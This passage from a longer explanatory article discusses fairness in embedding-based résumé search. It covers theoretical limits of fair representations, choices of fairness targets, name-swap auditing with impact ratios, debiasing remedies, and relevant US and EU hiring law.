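Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census data from 1994, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earned at least $50,000 a year. If a classifier predicts that equal shares of men and women earn that much, its error rates for the two groups must add up to at least 0.197. An ordinary neural network had error rates that added up to 0.275 and selection rates that were 0.189 apart. Zhao and Gordon then penalised the network whenever a second network could guess a person's gender from its internal vectors. A moderate penalty shrank the gap in selection rates to 0.032 and raised the sum of the errors only to 0.295. A penalty ten times as large shrank the gap only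 slightly further, to 0.028, but raised the sum to 0.360. Near-parity therefore added little error here, and most of the error came from the difficulty of the task and from too large a penalty, not from the theoretical minimum.

They also proved that making the groups' vectors similar helps to equalise their error rates when the same decision rule suits both groups. In the experiment, though, the difference in error rates fell only from 0.115 without the penalty to 0.112 with the largest penalty.

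### No guarantee for every future use

In *Impossibility results for fair representations*, Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) proved that no useful representation can guarantee that every classifier built on it will be fair. Some researchers had hoped that a regulator could provide this guarantee by cleaning a dataset once.

One obstacle is that the population can change. For any decision rule that accepts some people and rejects others, there is a possible pool of applicants in which it accepts everyone from one group and rejects everyone from the other. Lechner and colleagues illustrate the problem with a designer whose data contain 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from another, and a bank branch with 80 and 37 applicants from those groups. Demographic parity compares selection rates within groups, so a change in group sizes alone wouldn't affect it, but a change in which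 members of each group apply can. The proof uses an extreme pool, so the theorem rules out a guarantee for every possible pool but leaves open good results in pools that resemble the original data.

The other obstacle is that people may use the same representation for different tasks. If a representation allows a perfect classifier for each of two jobs, a malicious employer could use the classifier for one job to fill the other. Lechner and colleagues proved that both classifiers can satisfy equalized odds for both jobs only if the two groups are equally qualified for each job. The proof is wrong in one case, when the correct answers for the two tasks are exact opposites. An honest employer who uses each perfect classifier for its own job automatically satisfies equalized odds, so the result mainly limits protection against misuse.

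These theorems are consistent with earlier papers that reported fair representations. In most of those papers, the designer already knew the population used to measure fairness and, for equalized odds, the task labels too. *Fair Representation* (2021) similarly gives exact guarantees for several definitions of fairness only where those definitions don't conflict, and approximate guarantees elsewhere.

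A related theorem concerns attributes that nobody has named in advance. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) studies representations meant to reveal the task label and nothing beyond what the label implies. Suppose such a representation raises the accuracy of guessing the label from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. The paper proves that an attacker who knows the label can then guess some attribute more accurately with the representation than without it, by about the same factor or more. The proof assumes that the label is always somewhat uncertain, as it is when annotators disagree. If the data determine the label exactly, releasing only the label avoids this leak. The leaked attribute may be an artificial combination of features that nobody cares about, so the theorem doesn't rule out hiding one chosen attribute, such as gender.

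## What a mathematical target leaves out

Before an erasure method can calculate anything, someone has to supply a list of groups, a label for each person and a definition of success. Each of these requires judgments that can't be calculated. For example, the designers of a résumé search for engineers could want it to ignore gender, to balance the shortlist between men and women, or to correct for past discrimination. These similar-sounding aims can produce different shortlists.

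### Ignore, balance or correct

In an invented example, seven qualified engineers apply and the search shortlists four. Names and other gendered wording lower each woman's similarity to the job description by 0.02. Two of the women, F and G, also spent years at a company that refused to promote women. Their résumés list only junior posts, which lowers their similarity by another 0.06 each.

| Applicant | Current score | Gender ignored | Past discrimination corrected |
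|---|---|---|---|
| A (man) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| B (man) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| C (man) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| D (man) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| E (woman) | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| F (woman) | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| G (woman) | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

A and B are on every shortlist. The current search adds C and D. Ignoring gender would add C and E instead, requiring two men and two women would add E and F, and correcting for the lost promotions would add F and G.

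To make the search ignore gender, an engineer changes the vectors so that the 0.02 disappears. Deleting names and pronouns may not be enough. *Value Sensitive Design for Fair Online Recruitment* (He, Deng et al., 2025) cites an abandoned Amazon recruiting tool that put graduates of women's colleges at a disadvantage.

Software can balance a ranking without changing the vectors, but it then needs to know each applicant's gender. One such method, DetGreedy, fills the list from the top with the most relevant candidates while keeping each group's numbers between a set minimum and maximum. Correcting a disadvantage requires knowing who lost out and by how much, and neither the vectors nor the gender labels contain that information.

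The aims can also conflict. If an engineer erases gender from the vectors and keeps no separate record of it, the system can no longer balance the shortlist. A corrected search would fail the usual test of whether a system ignores gender, because a man with F's résumé would score 0.73 instead of 0.79.

The choice depends partly on why the scores differ. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) describes two assumptions behind fairness methods. One is that the data are close enough to the facts that matter, so ignoring gender may be sufficient. The other is that the groups are equally suited to the task overall, so a lopsided shortlist points to a flaw in the data, and balancing compensates for it. Correction can also rest on the view that F and G do have less senior experience, but that an employer shouldn't hold this against them. The scores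 are compatible with all three positions, so the résumés alone aren't enough to choose between them.

### Choosing the groups

A gender direction runs between "he" and "she", and most experiments on erasing gender use a label with two values. The calculation then either excludes non-binary applicants or puts them in a group they don't belong to. Blodgett and colleagues point to similar problems in software that works out whom a pronoun refers to, when its developers assume everyone is either male or female.

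Racial categories also vary by country. Wilson and Caliskan compared Black and White names because that division matters in American hiring. According to *AfriStereo* (2025), most bias tests follow Western social hierarchies and cover African identities and stereotypes less.

A target that covers only gender leaves out other complaints that job seekers make, possibly including the most common one. Kaya and Bogers (2025), in *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, surveyed 246 job seekers registered with Denmark's largest job portal. Of these, 74 said they had been treated unfairly while looking for work, and they suspected age far more often than any other cause. He, Deng and colleagues analysed posts from a large Reddit forum about jobs and found complaints about appearance, family and location, as well as the attributes that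 laws usually protect. Both studies record what people believe happened to them.

Balancing attributes one at a time can also miss groups defined by a combination of attributes. A shortlist of five Black women and five White men has equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers of Black and White people, but no Black men or White women. Adding every combination to the list of groups soon becomes impractical, since five yes-or-no attributes already produce 32 groups. WIDE+'s *Report second panel FINDHR conference 2025* (2025), on an EU project about discrimination in hiring software, describes the legal framework for discrimination based on combined attributes as not yet fully developed.

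When applicants don't state their gender or race, designers often guess it from the applicants' names. Wrong guesses can make a gap in selection rates look smaller than it is. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, the search selects 12% of the men and 8% of the women, and the guess is wrong for a random 10% of each group. The people labelled as men then have a selection rate of 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 8% = 11.6%, and those labelled as women have a rate of 8.4%. The measured gap is 3.2 points instead of 4. A name is a better guide to how others may perceive an applicant than to how the applicant identifies, so names are more suitable for name-swapping experiments than for recording who belongs to which group.

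### Choosing the label

The search also needs examples of qualified applicants, and past hiring decisions are a convenient source. Suppose 40% of applicants of each sex were suitable, but managers hired every suitable man and only half of the suitable women. Using those decisions as labels would mark 40% of the men and 20% of the women as qualified.

A search that exactly reproduces these decisions satisfies equalized odds, because in both groups it picks everyone with the label and nobody without it. Yet it misses half of the suitable women, and no accuracy test that uses the same label will reveal this. Comparing selection rates would reveal the gap between the groups, but not whether it came from discrimination or from a real difference in suitability.

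People asked to judge applicants afresh still have to decide what "qualified" means. One sales manager interviewed by Kaya and Bogers wanted personality to count as a qualification, and another employee wanted cultural fit to count. Company representatives admitted that they sometimes made the mistake of hiring people who resembled the existing team. A label based on cultural fit could easily record that resemblance as merit. Even accurate labels can carry past disadvantage forward, as F's and G's junior posts do. Kaya and Bogers leave open what makes someone qualified and who should decide.

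### Naming the harm

A definition of success should follow from the harm a system is supposed to prevent, but Blodgett and colleagues found that researchers often don't name that harm. Of the 146 papers they surveyed, 54 of which dealt with embeddings, 16% gave only a vague motivation or none. They found no apparent ethical concern in 32% of the papers, many of which focused on system performance instead. *EsBBQ and CaBBQ* (2025) reports that definitions of social bias are still often imprecise or inconsistent.

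Blodgett and colleagues ask researchers to state why a system's behaviour is harmful, in what way and to whom. In the résumé search, the allocational harm would be that women lose interviews, so the relevant measure is who gets interviewed. The representational harm would be that recruiters looking for leaders keep seeing pages of men, so the order of the results matters even if it doesn't affect who gets an interview. Lowering an association score between "engineer" and "he" might not prevent either harm.

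### What lies outside the system

Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness is a property of social and legal systems, such as employment, not of the software within them. They describe five "traps" that engineers can fall into when they leave out that social and legal setting.

The framing trap is to leave out the people who act on the output. A tool used in court might come with a guarantee of limited racial disparity if judges follow its risk categories, but the guarantee no longer holds if they follow them only in some cases. Similarly, the résumé search could produce a balanced shortlist of A, B, E and F, and a recruiter could still phone only A and B.

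The portability trap means reusing a solution where its assumptions no longer hold. For example, an equal split between men and women has a different effect when the job is nursing. The ripple effect trap means overlooking how a tool changes the behaviour of the people around it. Recruiters given a ready-made shortlist might stop looking for candidates themselves. The solutionism trap means forgetting that the best answer may involve no new technology.

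The formalism trap is to expect a formula to capture everything that fairness means. Firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing them for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. As a guideline, American regulators compare the selection rates of different groups and treat a ratio below 80% as a warning. Selbst and colleagues explain that this is only the first step of a legal test. The next steps are to determine whether the selection method relates to the job and whether an equally effective method would discriminate less. Software that only keeps the ratio above 80% leaves out these later steps.

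We can prove mathematically that two definitions of fairness conflict, as independence and separation do when groups aren't equally qualified, but the proof doesn't determine which one to give up. Selbst and colleagues argue that the choice should depend on the setting. When a résumé screen wrongly rejects someone, that person's application ends, but wrongly accepting someone only gives the employer a little extra work. (One sentence in the paper reverses these priorities, but the explanation after it is clear.) In criminal justice, wrongly labelling someone high-risk can keep that person in jail. The paper argues from examples and doesn't measure how often engineers fall into the traps it describes.

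### What affected people ask for

Blodgett and colleagues recommend starting from the experiences of the people a system affects, and several recent studies have asked such people to help define the target. Kaya and Bogers interviewed 40 people about a system that recommends CVs to recruiters. When asked to define fairness in hiring, most participants wanted recruiters to consider only qualifications, and so to ignore gender. When asked how to judge a list of 20 recommended candidates, many moved towards balancing gender and wanted to compare the list's make-up with that of the qualified pool.

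One participant imagined 25 qualified candidates, five of them women, and thought one in five of the people contacted should be a woman. A shortlist of ten would then include two women and eight men, or 40% of each group. Under an equal quota, it would include all five women but only a quarter of the 20 men. Only one participant fully supported equal quotas.

Few of these answers came from the people most at risk. Of the 40 participants, 26 worked for the company that runs the portal, and only two of the nine job seekers were women. Asking people to assess a whole list also encourages them to compare groups.

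*I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025) reports a credit-scoring study in which 26 people without AI training chose which features to protect, how to measure fairness and how much unfairness to accept. Experts who use the same dataset often check age, gender and foreign worker status. The participants chose six features on average, and 15 participants included whether the applicant had given a telephone number. None chose demographic parity as a fairness measure. For the most common choices, they tolerated deviations of about 3% to 6%, compared with the 10% or 20% that experts often allow.

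That last result depends partly on the study's design. The analysis left out four other participants, who were concerned with which information the model should use rather than with how its results differed between groups. The team allowed for such views in a later study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026). Eighteen participants wrote 47 criteria, 18 of which concerned how the model reaches its decisions. Half of the participants wanted to keep certain features, such as gender, out of the training data. He, Deng and colleagues call this approach generally ineffective because other details reveal the removed features. The participants' goal may be sound even if their method wouldn't achieve it, but checking whether a model meets that goal requires a record of gender.

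Some participants in the later study used demographic parity but combined it with a rule that changing a person's gender must not change the prediction. In the résumé example, these two requirements conflict, because ignoring gender selects three of the four men but only one of the three women.

Affected people also disagree with one another. *DisaBench* (2026), a language-model test designed with disability experts, found that annotators with different experiences of disability systematically disagreed about what counts as harm, for example in cases of pity. *WinoQueer-NL* (2026) asked Dutch-speaking LGBTQ+ people to rate how relevant and harmful each stereotype in a translated test was, and to suggest missing ones. Such work can correct a list that outsiders drew up, but someone still has to decide what to do when the ratings differ.

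### The case for an explicit target

People who judge applicants informally make all of these choices too, but without recording them. Employees of the Danish portal told Kaya and Bogers about customers who didn't want recent graduates, people close to retirement or women with small children. One recruiter expected to get distracted at around the twentieth CV, which sets a cut-off that nobody chose. An applicant who loses a place because of a written quota can at least dispute it, which is harder to do when the rule was never recorded.

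Explicit rules are also easier to test. Economists had to send out thousands of résumés to find out how employers respond to names, while anyone with access to a search system can change a name and run the search again. Kaya and Bogers point out that their measures could also be applied to the recruiters' choices. That would show whether the software is less fair than the people it assists, a comparison they haven't yet made.

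Selbst and colleagues accept part of this reply. They acknowledge that judges and probation officers can be biased without any software, and they don't reject mathematical definitions. They worry that developers will declare the problem solved once a system contains a fairness formula, and that code fixes a definition in place while society is still arguing about it. Publishing a target doesn't remove these dangers, but it gives people a specific definition to dispute.

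How much a stated aim helps depends on its wording. "Remove gender bias" could describe any of the three new shortlists, but "Shortlist women in proportion to their share of the applicants whom two recruiters judge to be qualified" commits the designers to one aim. It also exposes the plan's weakest part, the recruiters' judgement of who is qualified.

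## Auditing a system in use and correcting what the audit finds

Once designers have stated what a fair result would be, auditors can check whether a working system delivers it. The basic method is the one economists use to test employers, which the résumé experiments applied to embedding search. Outside researchers can rarely use it on commercial products, because most hiring software is proprietary. *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) mentions an exception in Britain, where the data protection regulator audited recruitment software and issued nearly 300 recommendations.

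### Setting up the test

Auditors should first write down one decision and one harm. In hiring, the decision might be who appears on the list that recruiters read, and the harm might be the interviews that qualified women lose. To audit that harm, they then have to count who makes the list.

The next step is to build matched documents, which are copies of the same résumé that differ in one signal. If the woman's copy has a different name and also mentions a women's chess club, the auditor can't tell which change affected the result. One copy should have no name. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, wrote three fictitious résumés, gave each of them 18 names that suggested Black, Hispanic or White men or women, and had 13 versions of eight chatbots rate them from 1 to 100. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the weakest résumé lower with a name than with the words "Name Redacted", whichever group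 the name suggested. The penalty averaged 8 points for White women and 17 to 24 points for the other five groups. The difference between groups matters because an equal penalty would be harmless in practice, since every real applicant has a name.

Auditors need to know how often each name occurs in text, because preferences between White and Black names reversed in Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 experiment when the names were equally common. Wilson and Caliskan counted how often their names occurred in Dolma, a public collection of training text. Names can also suggest social class, which is a reason to use several for each group. The copies of each profile should be equally long, and very short profiles need a separate test.

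Some résumés change rank after any edit, so the audit needs to measure this background noise. Webster submitted every résumé three times in fresh chats and found that two of the 13 versions gave very inconsistent ratings. An embedding model normally returns the same vector for the same text, so repeating the search would reveal little. A harmless change, such as using another name from the same group or a different file format, is more informative. Webster cites an audit of two commercial personality-prediction tools whose results varied with the résumé's file format.

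The test should apply the cut-off that recruiters use, because scores that meet the American four-fifths (80%) guideline at a lenient cut-off can fail it at a strict one.

### Selection rates and the impact ratio

Suppose auditors rank 100 résumés against a fixed set of competitors, first under women's names and then under men's. Under women's names 8 make the list, and under men's names 12 do. The impact ratio is the lower selection rate divided by the higher one:

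impact ratio = (8/100) / (12/100) = 0.67

This ratio is below four fifths, but the numbers are small. The table shows how the conclusion depends on the sample when the two groups contain different résumés.

| Résumés per group | On the list | Impact ratio | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 and 12 | 0.67 | 0.28 to 1.56 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 | 80 and 120 | 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.87 | 0.003 |
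| 100,000 | 11,500 and 12,000 | 0.96 | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.0005 |

The first row is compatible with both no difference and a very large one. The last row has the smallest p-value but the least important gap. An audit report should therefore give the selection rates, the ratio with its interval, and the p-value together.

When the same 100 résumés are tested under both a woman's and a man's name, only those whose outcome changes are evidence about the name's effect. If 8 make the list under women's names, and the same 8 plus 4 others make it under men's names, all four changes favour men and the p-value is 2 × (½)⁴ = 0.125. The totals would also be 8 and 12 if six résumés succeeded under both names, six only under a man's and two only under a woman's. Eight outcomes would then change with the name instead of four, and the p-value would be 0.29. The impact ratio is the same in both cases.

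The impact ratio depends on whether it compares selections or rejections. Selection rates of 8% and 12% give a ratio of 0.67, but the corresponding rejection rates of 92% and 88% give 0.96. The ratio also doesn't account for the order of the list, and it can hide opposite effects in different jobs. If a search picks 2 of 50 women and 10 of 50 men for engineering jobs, and the reverse for nursing jobs, the overall ratio is exactly 1. When an audit uses live applications instead of matched copies, the ratio reflects real differences in qualifications as well as bias.

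Auditors should also calculate rates for combined groups, such as race and gender together. On a human resources résumé, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated Black men 6.4 points below the nameless copy, but Black women 2.0 points above it and Hispanic men 0.8 points above. Averaging by race or gender alone would have reduced the gap to about 2 points. This result is only suggestive, because testing more groups creates more chances of a false alarm. Webster made 18 comparisons per chatbot version and counted a result as confirmed only if its p-value was below 0.05/18, or 0.0028. This result did not meet that threshold. Even with that rule, the chance of at least one false alarm across 13 versions is nearly even if the tests are independent, so it helps to decide in advance which comparisons matter most.

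### Checking that the system can do its job

A lottery or a system that gives everyone the same score would have an impact ratio close to 1. Webster calls this the "illusion of neutrality" and tested for it in two ways.

The first test paired each nameless résumé with the wrong jobs as well as the right one. For a job in human resources, GPT-4o gave the matching résumé 83 points and the other two 61 and 24. Grok 3 gave the three résumés 92, 92 and 89. Grok had also looked perfectly fair on two of the three résumés, with no difference between the six groups.

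In the second test, two résumés from the service industry competed for a post as finance director. One was well written, and the other used financial terms in absurd ways, such as by mentioning an overheard conversation about working capital. Grok scored the first résumé 15 and the second 92. One of Mistral's models scored them 10 and 89.5, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated both low. Grok seems to have been matching words, since it rejected the résumé that lacked financial terms. That rejection complicates Webster's conclusion that Grok couldn't tell relevant experience from irrelevant experience.

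These chatbots date from mid-2025 and aren't embedding models. But the tests transfer easily to embedding search, where rewarding matching vocabulary is an obvious risk. Auditors can add some mismatched and keyword-stuffed résumés to the pool and check that they stay off the list. Passing shows only that the system meets a low standard.

### Comparing the remedies

If the audit finds a problem, engineers can change the text, the model or the final ranking. The remedies differ in how directly anyone has tested them and in what they require.

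| Remedy | Tested on | New vectors for stored documents | Needs each person's group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another embedding model | Synthetic police reports and CVs | Yes | No |
| Names removed | Stories and news summaries | Yes | No |
| Gendered wording removed | Real résumés, synthetic CVs | Yes | No |
| Context added to the query | A toy search | No | No |
| Ranking model that separates word senses | Web passages | No | No |
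| Re-ranking to a target | Used in LinkedIn's recruiting search | No | Yes |

Changing the model is simple in principle, but vectors from different models aren't comparable, so engineers have to embed every document again. They also have to judge the new model by its rankings. *Auditing and Mitigating Demographic Bias in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems* (Dutta, 2026) reports that choosing a different model can reduce bias by 78%. But that figure compares score gaps, and ada-002, the model with the smallest gaps, had the largest changes in rank. Dutta plans to compare three retraining methods with just changing the model, but has no results yet.

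Removing names is the most obvious change to the text. Manchanda and Shivaswamy first measured how much names affect embeddings by putting 20 different sets of names into each of many film summaries. The average cosine similarity between versions of the same plot that differed only in names was between 0.68 and 0.89, depending on the model. They then had a language model delete the names of people, places and organisations before embedding.

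They then wrote ten sets of three paragraphs: a query, a paragraph with the same meaning but different names, and one with the same names but a different meaning. Most of the 14 models scored the paragraph with the same names as more similar to the query. The AUROC for picking the paragraph with the same meaning, where 0.5 is chance, was between 0.07 and 0.71 with the original text and at least 0.94 after anonymisation. These examples were designed to mislead the models. A second, more realistic test compared similarity scores with human ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Anonymisation improved the rank correlation for 13 of the 14 models, in one case from 0.245 to 0.327, but lowered it from 0.359 to 0.322 for voyage-3-lite.

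Neither test involved hiring. The tests' instructions keep "he" and "she" but delete organisations, which on a résumé would include employers and universities. Deleting only personal names would suit résumés better, and the software can keep the name in a separate field for contacting the applicant.

If the software deletes names to reduce bias, a name-swapping audit becomes useless, because two copies that differ only in the name become identical and the impact ratio is exactly 1. Auditors then have to vary another detail, such as club membership or attendance at a women's college.

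### Why gender survives the removal of names

*Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening* (Parasurama and Sedoc, 2021) measures how much gender information remains in résumés after explicit signs of gender are removed. Its sample pairs 174,000 men with 174,000 women who applied to eight American IT firms and had similar skills, experience and education, to exclude differences between occupations. A simple classifier trained to guess gender from word counts reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the full text and 0.78 without names and contact details. Also removing gendered words such as "waitress" lowered it to 0.75, and removing hobbies made no further difference. A language model given the same reduced text still reached 0.82.

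The clues include "scout" and "forklift" for men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley", a women's college, for women. Each is weak evidence alone, but together they are stronger. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and five independent details are each 1.5 times as common on women's résumés as on men's. The odds that a résumé with all five belongs to a woman are then 1.5⁵ to 1, or 7.6 to 1, a probability of 88%. Deleting one detail lowers that probability only to 84%.

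Parasurama and Sedoc then deleted the words that most strongly indicated gender. The gender classifier's AUROC was 0.72 after they deleted 10,000 words and 0.54 after they deleted 40,000. A second model, which predicted whether applicants got a callback, began to lose accuracy when the gender AUROC fell below about 0.7. This is unsurprising, because words that hint at gender can also describe skills, such as driving a forklift. The gender figures are probably too low, since Parasurama and Sedoc didn't retrain the gender classifier on the shortened résumés, and a new one might have found other clues. Using word vectors with the gender direction removed lowered the AUROC only from 0.68 to 0.67. Concept erasure removes more gender information, within the limits described earlier.

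Partial removal can still improve a shortlist considerably. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys used 24,000 synthetic CVs, each with a fair suitability score and a gender-biased one. They trained a network on the biased scores, as an employer with biased records would, and used the fair scores only to check the results. One remedy was to delete names, pronouns and titles from the biographies. Another was adversarial training, which discourages the network from encoding gender, as Zhao and Gordon's penalty does. The table gives averages over nine embedding models. The ratio compares the numbers of women and men in the top 100, and the last two columns show how many of the men and women who belonged there were included.

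| Treatment | Ratio in the top 100 | Deserving men found | Deserving women found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 93% | 40% |
| Adversarial training | 0.55 | 91% | 61% |
| Gendered wording deleted | 0.75 | 82% | 66% |
| Both | 0.76 | 88% | 69% |

Deleting the wording worked better than adversarial training and is much easier. A classifier could still guess gender from the shortened biographies with 75% to 80% accuracy, compared with at least 97% before the deletion. Adding adversarial training made little difference to the average ratio and lowered the ratio for some models, although it helped find more of the deserving candidates. Real CVs contain more varied clues to gender, so the gains may be smaller in practice.

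### Changing the search instead

Adding a sentence to the input takes almost no effort, but a neutral sentence can backfire. When Uriot added that a person's gender was unknown, all 48 test occupations, including "miner" and "carpenter", lay closer to words for women in 7 of the 19 models. Some of these models had already leaned that way.

Uriot therefore proposes two searches. The first states that the person is a woman and returns the top k documents. The second states that the person is a man and returns everything at least as similar to the new query as the lowest-ranked document from the first search. In a toy example, this found all 15 relevant documents, while an ordinary search for the top ten missed some. The comparison proves little, because a list of ten cannot include 15 documents. A recruiter with ten places would still have to shorten the list, and searching explicitly for women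 and men could raise legal questions.

A more ambitious option is to replace the model that orders the results. Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, used a language model that stores several "sense" vectors for each word. The output for position i in a text is a weighted sum over all words j and senses ℓ:

oᵢ = Σⱼ Σ_ℓ m_ℓ × α_ℓij × C(xⱼ)_ℓ

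Here C(xⱼ)_ℓ is sense ℓ of word j, α_ℓij is its weight in this context, and m_ℓ is a control engineers can set. Afzali and colleagues looked for the senses that carry gender by comparing pairs such as "he" and "she". A sense separates the genders if the two words' vectors for it point in opposite directions. The researchers set m_ℓ to 0.5 for the two most gendered senses and left it at 1 for the others.

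The test used 1,765 web searches that didn't mention gender. The correction reduced one bias score, the gap between the shares of top-ten passages that contain female words and male words, from 0.047 to 0.039. Ranking quality, the average of 1/rank for the right passage, fell from 0.334 to 0.325. Engineers can adjust the control without retraining, but they first have to adopt this unusual type of model, and the benefit was modest. The test counted pronouns and a few nouns in web passages, so it doesn't show whether the method would change which people a recruiter sees.

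Re-ranking methods such as DetGreedy change only the finished list. Parasurama and Sedoc mention that LinkedIn's recruiting search has used re-ranking to give results a chosen gender distribution. Re-ranking reaches its target by design, as long as the first stage of retrieval returns enough people from each group, but it doesn't correct unfair scores within a group.

Another approach is to train the scoring model with limits on group differences. Webster cites a study of about 400,000 candidates on one commercial hiring platform that does this. The impact ratios were 0.93 for Black and White candidates and 0.98 for women and men. People affiliated with the platform wrote the study.

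If names alone change the list, it is sensible to delete them before embedding, then delete obvious gendered wording. If a gap remains, the choice between a new model and re-ranking depends on whether the aim is to ignore gender or to balance the list. After any change, auditors should repeat the whole test, including the check on competence, because deleting too much text could make a system look fairer by making it perform worse.

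### What the law requires

American discrimination law applies to hiring regardless of the tools an employer uses. It covers disparate impact, where a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, even unintentionally. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) said in 2022 that using AI doesn't change employers' responsibility. According to Wilson and Caliskan, that guidance disappeared when the administration changed in January 2025, but the law stayed the same. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that the agency has not brought a case of its own over an employer's use of AI, so private lawsuits matter more.

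The most important case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, claims that Workday's screening software discriminated against him by race, age and disability. Workday sells the software to employers and doesn't hire the applicants. Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* explains that the court let the case proceed on the theory that Workday could be the employers' "agent", because it was plausible that they had delegated the job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. In June 2026 the judge also let claims under California law go ahead, and in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

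On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the court to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants, and to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists the three disputed features: one compares a résumé with a job posting, another measures how well an application matches a vacancy, and the third finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, that two different companies built the features, and that each customer configures them. A hearing is due on 9 March 2027, and the court hasn't yet decided whether the software discriminates.

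The agency theory depends on how much of the decision employers hand over, so it could cover a product that uses embeddings to decide who advances. A company that only supplies a general embedding model is further from the decision, and these rulings don't settle whether the theory covers it. Workday's argument about configuration is also a practical reason to audit each customer's setup separately.

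New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit from the past year for employers that rely heavily enough on software to score or rank applicants. They must also publish a summary with impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of these. The law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require a test of competence. It can apply to similarity scores from an embedding model, but the employer, not the model's maker, is responsible for complying. It doesn't cover searches through profiles of people who haven't applied.

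Enforcement of this law is a weak point. Wilson and Caliskan criticise its exemption for systems that work alongside human decision-makers, because firms judge for themselves whether they qualify. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a state audit in December 2025 found problems with enforcement.

Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence against discrimination claims since 1 October 2026. An employer there presumably can't blame an embedding model inside a product it bought. California has recognised discrimination based on combined characteristics since 2024, which gives auditors a legal reason to test combined groups.

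The EU's AI Act classes recruitment and candidate evaluation as high-risk uses of AI, which carry duties on bias, transparency and human oversight. An amendment has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). Human oversight may catch less bias than lawmakers hope. Webster cites an experiment in which about 60% of participants failed to notice that a hiring algorithm was biased, even when asked to look for bias.

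Under the Act, the intended use determines the risk class. An embedding model sold for general search isn't high-risk in itself, but a recruitment product that contains one is, and the main duties fall on the product's provider. Article 25 requires the provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed to comply, with an exception for some free open-source components. A provider that wants to audit its product properly should therefore agree on access to the embedding model before signing the contract.
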